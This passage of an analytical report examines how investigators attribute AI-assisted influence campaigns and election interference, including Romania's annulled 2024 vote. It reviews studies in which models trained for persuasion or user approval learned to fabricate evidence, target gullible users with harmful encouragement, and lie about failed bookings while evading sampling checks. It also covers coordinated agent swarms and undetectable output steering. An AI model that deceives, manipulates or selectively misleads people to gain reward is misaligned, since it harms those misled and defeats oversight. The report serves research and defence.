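Asking who gains is the weakest of these methods because too many people fit the answer. Anthropic also found a man in rural Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news supporting the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. The party stood to gain from every story, yet Anthropic found no proof that it had directed or funded him. A supporter acting on his own, someone making money from web traffic or a firm hoping to be hired could have produced the same stories.

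A hypothetical example shows why a payment record is stronger evidence of sponsorship than posts that favour a party. Suppose investigators start with a 20 per cent suspicion that a party ordered a campaign. The posts would certainly favour the party if it did, and would favour it 80 per cent of the time if somebody else did. Finding that the posts favour the party therefore raises the suspicion only to about 24 per cent. Now suppose investigators instead find a payment from the party to the operator, and that such records turn up in half of all cases where the party was behind the campaign and in 1 per cent of the others. That finding would raise the suspicion from 20 per cent to about 93 per cent.

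Technical evidence can mislead too. An internet address locates a machine, or the private network an operator uses to hide his location, but does not show who pays him. Contextual evidence still helps investigators decide whose payments to look for.

### Confidence in each link

Analysts usually grade their conclusions as low, moderate or high confidence. The grade reflects the quality of the evidence, and even a high-confidence conclusion can be wrong. NATO StratCom COE's *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (2026) treats confidence separately from the "spectrum of state responsibility". The distinction matters because an analyst can be sure that a state was involved but unsure whether it ran the operation, paid for it, encouraged it or merely tolerated it.

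Anthropic's 2026 cases vary in how confidently they identify a sponsor. Anthropic linked a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to United Arab Emirates officials with high confidence, partly because a file of standing instructions listed senior officials as the intended recipients. It thought a network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group was probably centrally directed, but could not verify the extent of control. In Kenya, it described a batch of political posts as plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but did not identify the organisation responsible. The person behind the posts had also used the same method to promote shops.

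Confidence in the first step of an attribution can make the whole attribution look more certain than it is. If investigators are 95 per cent sure that an account belongs to a certain firm, 80 per cent sure that the firm was working for a client, and 50 per cent sure that the client was a particular ministry, with each figure conditional on the previous step being right, the probability that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 38 per cent. A headline naming the ministry would probably be wrong, even if the investigators had correctly identified the account's owner.

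### What generative models remove, and what they record

Researchers could once link accounts by the mistakes that operators repeated when writing in a foreign language, or by the identical text that small teams posted under many names. A language model writes fluently in dozens of languages and can reword one message for every account. The French network also rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different audiences, so two of its articles might differ in both wording and politics.

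Older kinds of clues to a campaign's origin, such as word choice, can survive where its operators don't use the AI model. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts, very likely in Russia, that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel called the International Burke Institute. The operators told ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to remove any sign that a Russian had written their posts. But the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models, and one of its articles called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, so a German or English writer is unlikely to have chosen it.

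The model's provider also has a record of the operators' instructions. Where an outsider sees a post by an apparent American, the provider may see that someone asked for it in Russian. Similar wording can now link sets of instructions, as it once linked posts. Anthropic found files of guidance that operators had reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. Conversations with a chatbot can also reveal who the operators are. Three Iranian groups hid their location from Anthropic's systems but repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation.

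OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) relies on similar disclosures. One group of users, writing in Chinese, asked for comments in the voices of ordinary Americans who blamed data centres for their electricity bills, and uploaded work reports about their methods. OpenAI concluded that they probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company serving provincial governments. A second group used vocabulary typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution employed them.

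These records have gaps. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different AI models at different stages, so no single provider holds the whole record. An operator who runs a freely available model on their own computers leaves no logs with any provider. Providers also usually can't see what happens to material after it leaves their service, so they depend on platforms and outside researchers to learn where it was posted. Anthropic began investigating a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers at All Eyes on Wagner, and a Kenyan one after a tip from OpenAI.

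### The account holder and the client

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. The operator gave each account a persona with its own politics. Claude wrote the personas' replies and decided whether an account should comment on, like, share or ignore a particular post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of the content went viral.

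As with the delegated claim, others set the goal and the model chose many of the ways to pursue it. Another model might have picked different posts to answer, but it would still have served the clients. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state campaigns but did not confirm that any state was involved.

Inferring a sponsor from the causes its accounts support, a common shortcut, is also unreliable when one firm works for several clients. If the same set of accounts supports the left in one country and the right in another, an investigator may conclude that the aim is chaos, or that the accounts are unrelated, when the firm has two clients. Language models make this work cheaper because the firm no longer needs a team of writers for each language and cause.

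The cases published since show how often the trail ends at the contractor or the person at the keyboard.

| Operation | Who used the model | Who ordered the work | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that commented and shared on a model's decision | A commercial operator | Several clients, unnamed | Anthropic, 2025 |
| 70 false news sites | A French advertising agency | Unconfirmed customers | Anthropic, 2026 |
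| Fake news favouring the Awami League | One man in Bangladesh | No proof of any sponsor | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Posts against American data centres | Probably a private Chinese company | Probably provincial governments | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| International Burke Institute | Users very likely in Russia | Not identified | OpenAI, August 2026 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | One person | Emirati officials, with high confidence | Anthropic, 2026 |

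The people who carry out a covert campaign may not know who they work for. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a research centre in Latin America that a Russian operation used to damage Ukraine's reputation. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the centre's local staff interviewed experts in good faith, apparently unaware of the Russian connection. An investigator who looked no further than the staff would have blamed people the operation had deceived. OpenAI did not identify the ultimate operators.

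The same OpenAI report covers an Iranian operation that placed nearly 100 articles in real publications under the names of seven invented journalists. Here the useful evidence came from platform data. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026), Instagram's data placed the account of one supposed American freelancer in Iran. OpenAI thought the work was consistent with a hired commercial actor, so the client may again be someone other than the operator.

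Internal documents also need checking, because contractors have a reason to exaggerate to their clients. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to write reports on their achievements and asked it to find local incidents they could claim credit for without having been involved. A provider that reads such a report learns what the contractor wanted the client to believe, which may be quite different from what happened.

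Outsiders can rarely check the providers either, since the logs are private and the companies choose which cases to publish. The providers can also have an interest in what they report. OpenAI depends on data centres, and its June report concerned criticism of data centres and false claims about its own security. OpenAI rated the campaign's reach at the bottom of the scale, and its interests don't justify dismissing the findings, but they are a reason to want evidence that others can verify. Hybrid CoE's *Attribution of information influence operations is broken* similarly argues that governments and companies holding secret evidence need capable researchers who work from open sources if they want people to regard their attributions as apolitical.

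### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had trailed well behind in the polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23 per cent of the vote. He had promoted himself heavily on TikTok and declared no campaign spending. On 4 December, outgoing president Klaus Iohannis declassified assessments by the intelligence services and the interior ministry.

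These documents contained fairly specific technical and behavioural evidence. The domestic intelligence service described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them were created in 2016 and had done little until 11 November. The service also identified a Romanian, Bogdan Peșchir, whose account had paid $381,000 in a month to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu.

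The case against Russia relied much more on context. The foreign intelligence service described Russia's hostile activity towards Romania in general, and the interior ministry compared one influencer campaign with an earlier Russian operation in Ukraine. Georgescu had praised Vladimir Putin and opposed aid to Ukraine, so Russia stood to gain from his victory. The published documents included no record of an order or payment from the Russian state.

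On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election, citing undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technology and artificial intelligence in the campaign. The court did not have to identify the sponsor, because a large paid campaign contradicts a declaration of no spending, whoever paid for it. However, the published assessments covered coordinated accounts and paid influencers far more than generated text, so they give little support to the claim that generative AI decided the election.

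Two weeks later, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the money behind the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a governing party with its own candidate in the race. The interior ministry had compared the campaign to a Russian operation. The party had hired an agency, which reached more than 100 influencers through an online marketplace. The influencers described the qualities of an ideal president without naming anyone, and many comments beneath their videos named Georgescu. The party said it had ordered a different campaign and that somebody had diverted it.

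In this part of the case, a party that wanted Georgescu to lose paid for a campaign that benefited him. An investigator asking who gained would have suspected Georgescu or Russia. If the party's explanation is true, others exploited a campaign they had not paid for. Russia may still have been involved in the rest of the activity, because finding one payer does not rule out others. Similarly, Peșchir's payments show that he, a Romanian, funded Georgescu's promoters, but not whether anyone asked him to or repaid him.

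TikTok's ranking affected how far all this spread. In February 2025, Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, described how coordinated comments and hashtags could make a subject look popular, so that the recommender showed it to more people. The coordinated accounts gave the ranking more of these signals, and without the ranking the paid videos would have reached mostly the influencers' own followers. But Georgescu also had real supporters, whose views and comments fed the same system. Only TikTok has the data to separate their activity from the coordinated activity, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many votes either changed.

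The intelligence service also accused TikTok of giving Georgescu an advantage by not labelling his material as a candidate's, which TikTok denied, saying it had not favoured him. Before the repeated election in May 2025, the campaign group Global Witness set up a few test accounts and found that TikTok showed them nearly three times as much far-right content as other political content. The test was small and concerned a different vote, and its result could reflect engagement with far-right content as easily as an intention to help the far right. A later section covers the European Union's proceedings against TikTok.

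In September 2025, Romania's prosecutor general, Alex Florența, went further and presented the online campaign as part of a Russian hybrid operation. His office charged Georgescu over an alleged plot to cause unrest after the annulment, which Georgescu denies. A conviction would not establish who paid for the TikTok campaign, because the charges concern his alleged conduct after the vote. In February 2026, the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee published statements in which TikTok told the European Commission that it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts tied to Georgescu's campaign. Both TikTok and the Romanian authorities had an interest in the conclusions they reached.

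The evidence made public by early 2026 supports high confidence that Georgescu benefited from paid promotion he had not declared, and that Romanians supplied at least some of the money. Russian involvement is plausible, and officials have asserted it increasingly firmly, but the published evidence does not show that Russia directed or paid for the campaign as a whole. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on classified intelligence alone, because outsiders could not verify the grounds.

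### Why governments name a culprit, or keep quiet

Officials decide both who was behind a campaign and whether to say so publicly. *Disinformation, Deterrence and the Politics of Attribution* (Hedling and Ördén, 2025, *International Affairs*) argues that the decision to go public depends on political risks at home and abroad, which keep changing. It distinguishes three strategies: naming the culprit publicly, withholding the name despite having evidence, and letting an international body or another credible organisation name the culprit.

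The US response to Russian interference in the 2016 election shows why timing matters. Barack Obama's administration had evidence of the interference during the campaign but imposed sanctions only on 29 December, after the vote. A Senate committee later found that the administration had held back partly for fear of seeming to help one candidate. The delay left Obama open to the charge of weakness, and Donald Trump used it to blame him.

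During Germany's 2021 election, officials did not publicly blame Russia for a smear campaign against Annalena Baerbock, the Green candidate for chancellor. Hedling and Ördén think the officials probably wanted to avoid further polarisation, since many of the sexist attacks on her came from within Germany. During the COVID-19 pandemic, European governments left it to the European Union's diplomatic service to name Russia and China, so they did not have to accuse their own citizens.

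Hedling and Ördén infer motives from public documents and the order of events, and say they cannot establish causes. As the German case shows, outsiders cannot tell whether a government is silent for political reasons or because its evidence is too thin to publish. Their argument is stronger as a warning that silence does not prove that nothing happened, and that a government's decision to go public depends on more than the strength of its evidence.

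That warning applies to Romania. Iohannis had once led the National Liberal Party, whose candidate had just lost, and blaming a foreign actor was more convenient for the governing parties than admitting their own unpopularity. The assessments may still be correct, because benefiting from an accusation is only weak evidence that it is false, just as benefiting from a campaign is only weak evidence of having sponsored it.

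A mistaken attribution harms the people it names and lets the real sponsor carry on. It can also discredit citizens who sincerely hold the same opinion. Many Americans object to data centres without prompting from China, and OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting real concerns. When the European Union blamed foreign states for pandemic falsehoods, the research group EU DisinfoLab objected that most of the falsehoods came from inside the Union and needed a different remedy.

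Officials can also overestimate an adversary's influence. *Disinformation in international politics* (2019) examined Russia's campaign against the Baltic states, where one would expect disinformation to work best, and concluded that its strategic effects had been exaggerated. The Russian operators in Latin America were already looking for events to claim as their own work, so a government that wrongly blamed them for one would have supported their claim to whoever was paying them.

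## When the system chooses means that nobody specified

Investigators of a covert campaign usually try to find out who set its goal. With the delegated claim in the hospital example, everyone may know that the campaign wanted votes, but nobody at the campaign chose the lie, because training or an automated agent determined how to pursue the goal. Researchers have produced manipulative behaviour this way several times, mostly in simulations where language models also play the voters or users.

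### How a reward for votes can favour a lie

The process needs a result that a computer can score, a model that writes varied messages, and a procedure that makes high-scoring messages more common. Suppose a campaign has a model write pairs of speeches, asks a panel to choose between the two, and trains the model further on the winners. At first, 6 per cent of the speeches contain an invented statistic, and those speeches win 60 per cent of their contests. Their share among the winners is then

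new share = old share × (win rate ÷ 50 per cent)

which gives 6 × 1.2, or 7.2 per cent. If the model learns to write like the winners and the advantage lasts, five rounds bring the share to about 15 per cent. The panel only chose the speeches it liked, and the campaign only kept the winners. If invented statistics had won 40 per cent of their contests, the same procedure would have made them rarer, so the result depends on what the audience prefers.

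Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models to play the prosecutor in historical cases from London's Old Bailey court. Another model played a juror and stated how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was essentially

reward = final probability of conviction − initial probability

with a small bonus for using the right format. The formula has no term for whether the evidence exists. With a juror who started at 10 per cent, one model's average gain rose from 49 to 86 percentage points during training. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

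Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count any evidence not on the list as fabricated. Logical arguments were also associated with larger gains, but the reward did not favor them over fabrications.

### Training models to win simulated elections

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a similar procedure for election speeches. They took two freely available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the biographies of real candidates, 1,024 for training and another 1,024 for testing. A model wrote two short speeches for each candidate, with instructions to be compelling but faithful to the biography. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty voters with different characters, who commented on the speeches and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the speeches that most voters preferred. In a second version, "text feedback", they also trained it to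 predict the voters' comments.

The table compares the trained models with the originals, in per cent.

| Model and method | Contests won against the original | Speeches with added figures | Speeches with populist phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning speeches only | 52.4 | 5.7 → 7.0 | 26.7 → 30.0 |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0 | 5.7 → 7.2 | 26.7 → 29.9 |
| Llama, winning speeches only | 54.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 | 23.0 → 24.5 |
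| Llama, text feedback | 54.9 | 5.1 → 6.4 | 23.0 → 25.0 |

El and Zou's abstract reports a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share alongside 22.3 per cent more disinformation. The vote gain comes from Llama with text feedback, and the rise in disinformation comes from Qwen without it, where vote share rose only 2.4 points. In absolute terms, training added invented figures to about 13 to 15 more speeches per thousand. The original models already produced invented figures, so about four-fifths of those in the trained models' speeches would probably have appeared without any training on votes. An investigator who found an invented figure could not tell from the speech alone whether that training had caused it.

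The labels also need careful interpretation. El and Zou count as disinformation any number missing from the model's instructions, even if it is true. Their check for populism looks for phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which honest campaigns also use. In one example, training replaced a candidate's description as a "defender of our Constitution" with an attack on the "radical progressive left". The new wording is more divisive, but it is not hidden and makes no factual claim that anyone could easily check.

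The study's main weakness is its simulated voters. The two sample characters in the paper are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. When El and Zou replaced the characters with demographic profiles that gave only a voter's age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, populist phrases rose by 19 per cent on average, but added figures did not rise. The means a system learns in training therefore depend on how researchers simulate the voters.

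El and Zou tested only the sales version of their experiment on real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 choices. This suggests that what a model learns from simulated customers can also appeal to real ones, but the test did not cover political speeches or measure whether falsehoods helped. El and Zou acknowledge that real voters can also draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications. The best evidence from real people is still Hackenburg and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that methods which made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

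Little would stop a campaign from trying this. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's request to train one of its models on election content, but a campaign could train a model on its own computers without a provider's approval. The reported experiments took about 75 hours on a single high-end processor.

### Learning whom to mislead

A chatbot can adjust its answers to the person it is talking to, whereas a speech reaches every voter in the same form. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with a version of Llama that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. After each round of conversations, they made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then repeated the process with the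 new model.

In one setting, users asked about politicised subjects. The model already tended to agree with them, and training made it endorse even extreme views. In another, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or violence. Some users, called "gameable" by the researchers, gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

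Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not distinguish this model from the original. A campaign chatbot that learned to be selective in the same way would be hard to catch by sampling. If it lied only to the most trusting 2 per cent of voters, staff who read 100 random conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing no lies. If they saw one or two, they would probably take them for ordinary mistakes.

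Williams and colleagues tested this targeting in therapy conversations, not political ones, and without real users. They argue that their result matters as long as a small minority of real people give ratings like those of the gameable users. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human approval learned to mislead real people about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

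### Agents that coordinate with little direction

A sponsor can also leave open how a group of accounts works together. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network of 50 agents, all running on the same language model. The researchers told ten of them to promote a candidate and a hashtag. In one version, these ten did not know who their teammates were. In a second they did, and in a third they also met regularly to vote on strategy.

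When the campaign agents knew who their teammates were, the proportion of their re-shares that went to one another rose from 82 to 96 per cent. Letting them vote on strategy as well did not raise it further (94 per cent). Ordinary agents re-shared the average campaign post 0.75 times when the campaign agents did not know their teammates, 1.02 times when they did, and 1.19 times when they also voted on strategy.

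Orlando and colleagues write that none of the agents received explicit guidelines on coordination, but in their appendix they describe the prompt that named the teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". The improvement may therefore partly reflect those instructions. The first version, in which the agents were not told about one another, is better evidence of coordination without direction. Only nine of the other 49 accounts belonged to the campaign, so an agent that re-shared at random would have chosen a teammate about 18 per cent of the time. The agents chose a teammate 82 per cent of the time, presumably because they all looked for posts that served the same goal.

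This complicates the behavioural evidence that investigators use against covert campaigns. Accounts that constantly amplify one another may have a common instruction but no shared plan or commander. The simulation had only three runs per version, and its ordinary users were language models too.

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for campaigns of up to 100,000 agents, in which a hidden manager directs the accounts that post. The simulator runs each campaign with and without these accounts and treats the difference in the simulated public's views as the campaign's effect. This is a counterfactual test with a complete record of who saw what, which no investigator of a real campaign has. However, the researchers set the rules for how much a post changes a simulated citizen's views, and they state that the result does not estimate persuasion in the real world.

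Several of the same researchers had contributed to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a warning published in *Science* in January 2026. Schroeder and colleagues describe groups of AI agents that have lasting identities, coordinate towards shared objectives, adapt to reactions as they happen, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They point out that such a swarm would blur the line between central command and behaviour that emerges from the group. A sponsor might set the goal and check in occasionally while the agents worked out the messages and divided the work.

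They call the harms they foresee "conditional claims", and their comparison with Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter shows how much would have to change for those harms to occur. In that operation, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The commercial persona service that Anthropic exposed in 2025 had some features of a swarm, but its clients set the goals.

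### What it means for a system to intend something

In these cases a person supplies the end, and the question is whether the system intends the means. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose that, roughly, an agent intends to bring about an outcome by an action if it would no longer prefer that action to all its alternatives if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. The definition assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, where utility is a score for how much it values each outcome.

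Suppose a campaign bot always sends the message that wins the most votes. The false hospital claim wins 300 by making people believe that the candidate voted to close the hospital, and a true message about bus fares wins 200, so the bot sends the claim. Now suppose people were going to believe the hospital story whatever the bot sent. Sending the bus message would then yield 500 votes, 300 from the belief and 200 from the fares, compared with 300 for sending the claim, so the bot would switch. The bot therefore sent the claim in order to create the belief, and by this definition it intended to create it.

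Suppose the claim also frightens some patients into cancelling appointments. The bot would have sent the claim even if they were going to cancel anyway, because 300 votes are more than 200. So it caused the cancellations without intending them.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, wanted legal definitions of intent that depend as little as possible on how an AI system works inside. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) summarises his criteria. An agent can intend only results that it foresees, but those results need not be likely, and an attempt that fails can still be intentional. Intent depends on the agent's own beliefs about cause and effect, even if they are wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition does not meet several of these criteria.

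*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) adds oblique intent, a criminal law concept that covers side effects an actor knows will follow. If the bot predicted the cancelled appointments, it would intend them in this wider sense. The extension also does not require an observer to know what the system values, which is useful because nobody can read a language model's values directly.

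Asking the model for its reasons is not a reliable substitute. When Williams and colleagues let one of their trained models write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply.

A test based on behaviour avoids this problem. The one mentioned earlier, from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. A thermostat by itself fails this test, because if somebody rewired a house so that the boiler cooled the rooms, the thermostat would still switch the boiler on when it was cold.

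### Would the bot drop the claim?

The test for the campaign bot is whether it would keep making the hospital claim once the claim stopped winning votes, which depends on how the campaign built the bot.

| How the bot works | When the claim stops winning votes | What selected the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed model misread the voting record | The claim stays | Nothing; it is an error |
| The campaign trained a model on votes and then left it unchanged | The claim stays until someone retrains the model | The earlier training |
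| Software keeps whichever messages are winning the most votes | The claim disappears as results come in | The model and the software together |
| An agent reads the results and plans its next messages | The claim disappears once the agent reads them | The agent |

The second row qualifies the test in the first section of this report, which treats a claim that persists as probably an error. A model can also repeat a claim out of habit after being trained on votes. To tell the two apart, the campaign could have the version from before that training write about the same candidate, or retrain the model with a reward that penalizes the claim, but outsiders can rarely do either.

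It also matters who does the adapting. If the claim disappears because a staff member read the polls and rewrote the prompt, the agent that the test detects is the staff member, not the system.

Even a bot that drops the claim may not have intended to deceive anyone. Wei and colleagues asked their prosecutor models whether the models' own fabricated claims were true. As training progressed, the models got worse at recognising their fabrications, even though the fabrications became easier to recognise. They also did worse during a trial than outside one. Such a model can intend a juror to believe a claim without intending the juror to believe something false. The difference may not matter to the person who is misled, but it matters to an investigator who wants to call the claim a lie by the system.

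The objective would belong to the system in a stronger sense if the system kept pursuing it after the campaign changed its instructions. Suppose the campaign tells the bot to stop seeking votes and only answer questions about polling hours. A bot that kept finding new claims that won votes would be pursuing votes as its own objective, whereas one that just kept repeating the hospital claim would be showing a habit. Schroeder and colleagues warn that groups of agents might abandon the constraints their designers set, but that is a projection. In Orlando and colleagues' study, the agents invented tactics, but the researchers had assigned the candidate and hashtag they promoted.

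### Does this only describe optimisation?

A sceptic can reply that a spreadsheet that ranks advertisements by donations and keeps the best one would also drop a failing advertisement, and nobody thinks the spreadsheet has intentions. On this view, saying that the bot "intended" to mislead voters adds nothing to saying that somebody optimised for votes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) similarly argues that studies of "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue their own aims, often describe models as having beliefs and goals when the findings do not justify that language. In one experiment, a model wrote positive comments about a company on request and later failed to mention the request. The researchers interpreted this omission as spontaneous deception.

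The criticism is a good reason not to infer a mind from a transcript. But the working notion of intent does not require a mind, and it supports predictions that we could not make by treating the claim as an error. If the bot misread the voting record, correcting the record should end the problem. If the bot selects whatever wins votes, blocking the hospital claim will probably lead it to another falsehood, perhaps about a school.

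Williams and colleagues saw a substitution of this kind. In one of their settings, a booking assistant learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded, because admitting the error earned bad ratings. When the researchers filtered out conversations that another model judged harmful, the assistant stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

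The sceptic is also right that somebody chose what to optimise, and that person is still involved even if we describe the bot as an agent. The campaign chose to reward votes and could have rewarded something else as well. Wei and colleagues found that better fabrication detection alone did not reliably make their models more honest. They got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by telling the models which strategies were acceptable, showing them some honest examples, and subtracting reward when they used other strategies. A campaign that rewards a bot for votes alone has skipped those steps, and how much blame it deserves for that is a question for a later section.

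## Chatbots that give political answers: where a slant comes from

Many voters ask political questions of general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which no campaign has told to win votes. *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026) reports that nearly 5 per cent of voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the United Kingdom's local elections in May 2026, and that one in seven were open to doing so. An assistant can favour one side even if nobody has told it to. The slant may come from any of several layers of the product, and different people control them.

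### The layers of a deployed chatbot

| Layer | Who controls it | Whether a tilt there would be deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The developer selects it, but millions of other people wrote it | Usually not, unless the developer filters it by politics or somebody plants text |
| Post-training | The developer, and the people who rate answers for it | A rule about political answers is deliberate; the raters' own tastes may enter unnoticed |
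| System prompt | The deployer | The wording is deliberate, though its effects may go further than intended |
| Retrieved web pages | The deployer's search software, and the authors of the pages | Seldom for the deployer; often for an author who writes for chatbots |
| Adjustments during generation | Whoever runs the model | The adjustment is deliberate, but a political side effect may not be |
| Advertising | The deployer and its advertisers | The payment is deliberate; a tilt could also follow from a purely commercial target |
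| The user's own wording | The user | Seldom |

The same company often develops and deploys a well-known chatbot. Finding the layer a slant comes from may therefore not change which company is involved, but it helps show whether anyone there chose the slant.

Adjustments during generation are the least familiar source of slant. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software can raise or lower those probabilities before a token is picked, without retraining the model. Google's SynthID-Text does this to leave a statistical watermark that a detector can recognise. The same technique could shift an answer about regulation towards compliance costs and away from consumer protection without making any sentence in it false.

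Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, reports that OpenAI introduced advertisements in some products in 2026 but decided not to accept political ones during the election cycle. Erikson points to a less direct risk, that advertising gives a company a reason to steer conversations towards subjects where it can insert an advertisement.

Users can also supply the slant. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* describes a test of five chatbots on elections in New York, in which reporters posed as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter. Every chatbot at first declined to recommend candidates. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list, all but Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative voter lists that matched their stated politics. Because these partisan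 lists followed the user's politics, they do not show that the chatbots are biased toward either party.

Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, measured how much a few words in a prompt can change a model's political answers. They asked six small models how likely they were to endorse tweets about the war in Ukraine, on a scale from 1 to 5. For tweets that used techniques such as name-calling or loaded language, the average rating was 2.1 when the prompt told the model that it was a typical social media user, 2.4 when it was a left-leaning one and 3.4 when it was a right-leaning one. The researchers assigned these identities to the models, so the effect may be different when a user mentions her own politics.

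An auditor's wording can also distort a test. To reduce this risk, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, showed nine models 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. They asked for each model's position on each post in seven ways and discarded cases where the answers were inconsistent. Most models supported posts from Ukrainian political groups and opposed those from Russia's ruling party. Either similar training text or similar post-training would explain why models from different developers agree.

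### Why the answers alone cannot identify the layer

In the preprint *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Augusto Camargo (2026), a consultant in São Paulo, formally sets out the problem facing an auditor who can question a chatbot and read its answers but cannot look inside it. He argues that an operator can make a model produce any mix of answers by adjusting probabilities during generation, as long as the model already gives each of those answers some of the time. A different model could produce the same mix without any adjustment, and the auditor could not tell which of the two was answering.

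Suppose a chatbot is asked to choose between policy A and policy B, and the model behind it picks each half of the time. The operator multiplies the probability of A by 1.4 and that of B by 0.6, so the chatbot now picks A 70 per cent of the time. Another company trains its model on different text, and that model picks A 70 per cent of the time without any adjustment. An auditor who asks each chatbot the question a thousand times will get A about 700 times from both. Asking a million times would measure the 70 per cent more precisely but would not show which chatbot had been adjusted.

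The proof is elementary. The operator multiplies the probability of each answer by

wanted share ÷ original share

which for policy A is 70 ÷ 50, or 1.4. This always gives the wanted share, unless the original share is zero. Camargo calls the proposition deliberately simple and says that the same ambiguity extends to hidden prompts, retrieved pages and post-training. In the example, 70 per cent could mean that an employee typed an instruction yesterday, or that people who prefer policy A have written more about it online.

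The proposition establishes what is possible, and Camargo says he has no evidence of major providers secretly steering political answers. The proposition also lets the operator use a different adjustment for every question. A real intervention is likely to be cruder and may also affect unrelated subjects. The answers can then make one layer much more likely than another to be the source of the slant, though they can't prove it.

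### Evidence that narrows the search

The most direct test compares the bare model with the finished product. Many developers sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets programmers use a model without some parts of the consumer app. If the model favours policy A 50 per cent of the time through the API and 70 per cent in the app, the cause is probably something the app adds. If the figure is 70 per cent in both, training is the more likely cause, although both may include the same hidden instruction.

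Someone who controls the product can also change one layer and leave the rest alone. The German service Wahl.Chat answers questions about parties from their manifestos and tells the user when a manifesto does not cover the point (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025, *Fact check*). Running the same model with open web search and then with manifestos only would show how much of a slant came from the web pages.

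Auditors can also ask a chatbot the same questions every day. A tilt that appears overnight suggests a new prompt, different search results or a new version of the model, since unchanged training text can't explain a sudden shift. Camargo points out that a statement such as "model X is biased" is incomplete without a date, because a company can change the layers around a model without changing its name.

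Published system prompts let outsiders match changes in wording with changes in a chatbot's answers, as long as the live system uses the published text and nothing else. Only the company, or an auditor it gives access to, can confirm that. Camargo proposes a cryptographically signed record of the model, adjustments and other settings running at a given time. The public would not need to see the settings themselves, but an authorised auditor could check that the company had not altered the system since its last evaluation. The record would not show whether the settings were politically fair.

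### Grok in 2025

Grok replies to posts on X in public, so many people could see its answers when it went wrong. Its developer, xAI, explained more about these failures than companies usually do, and its explanations covered several layers.

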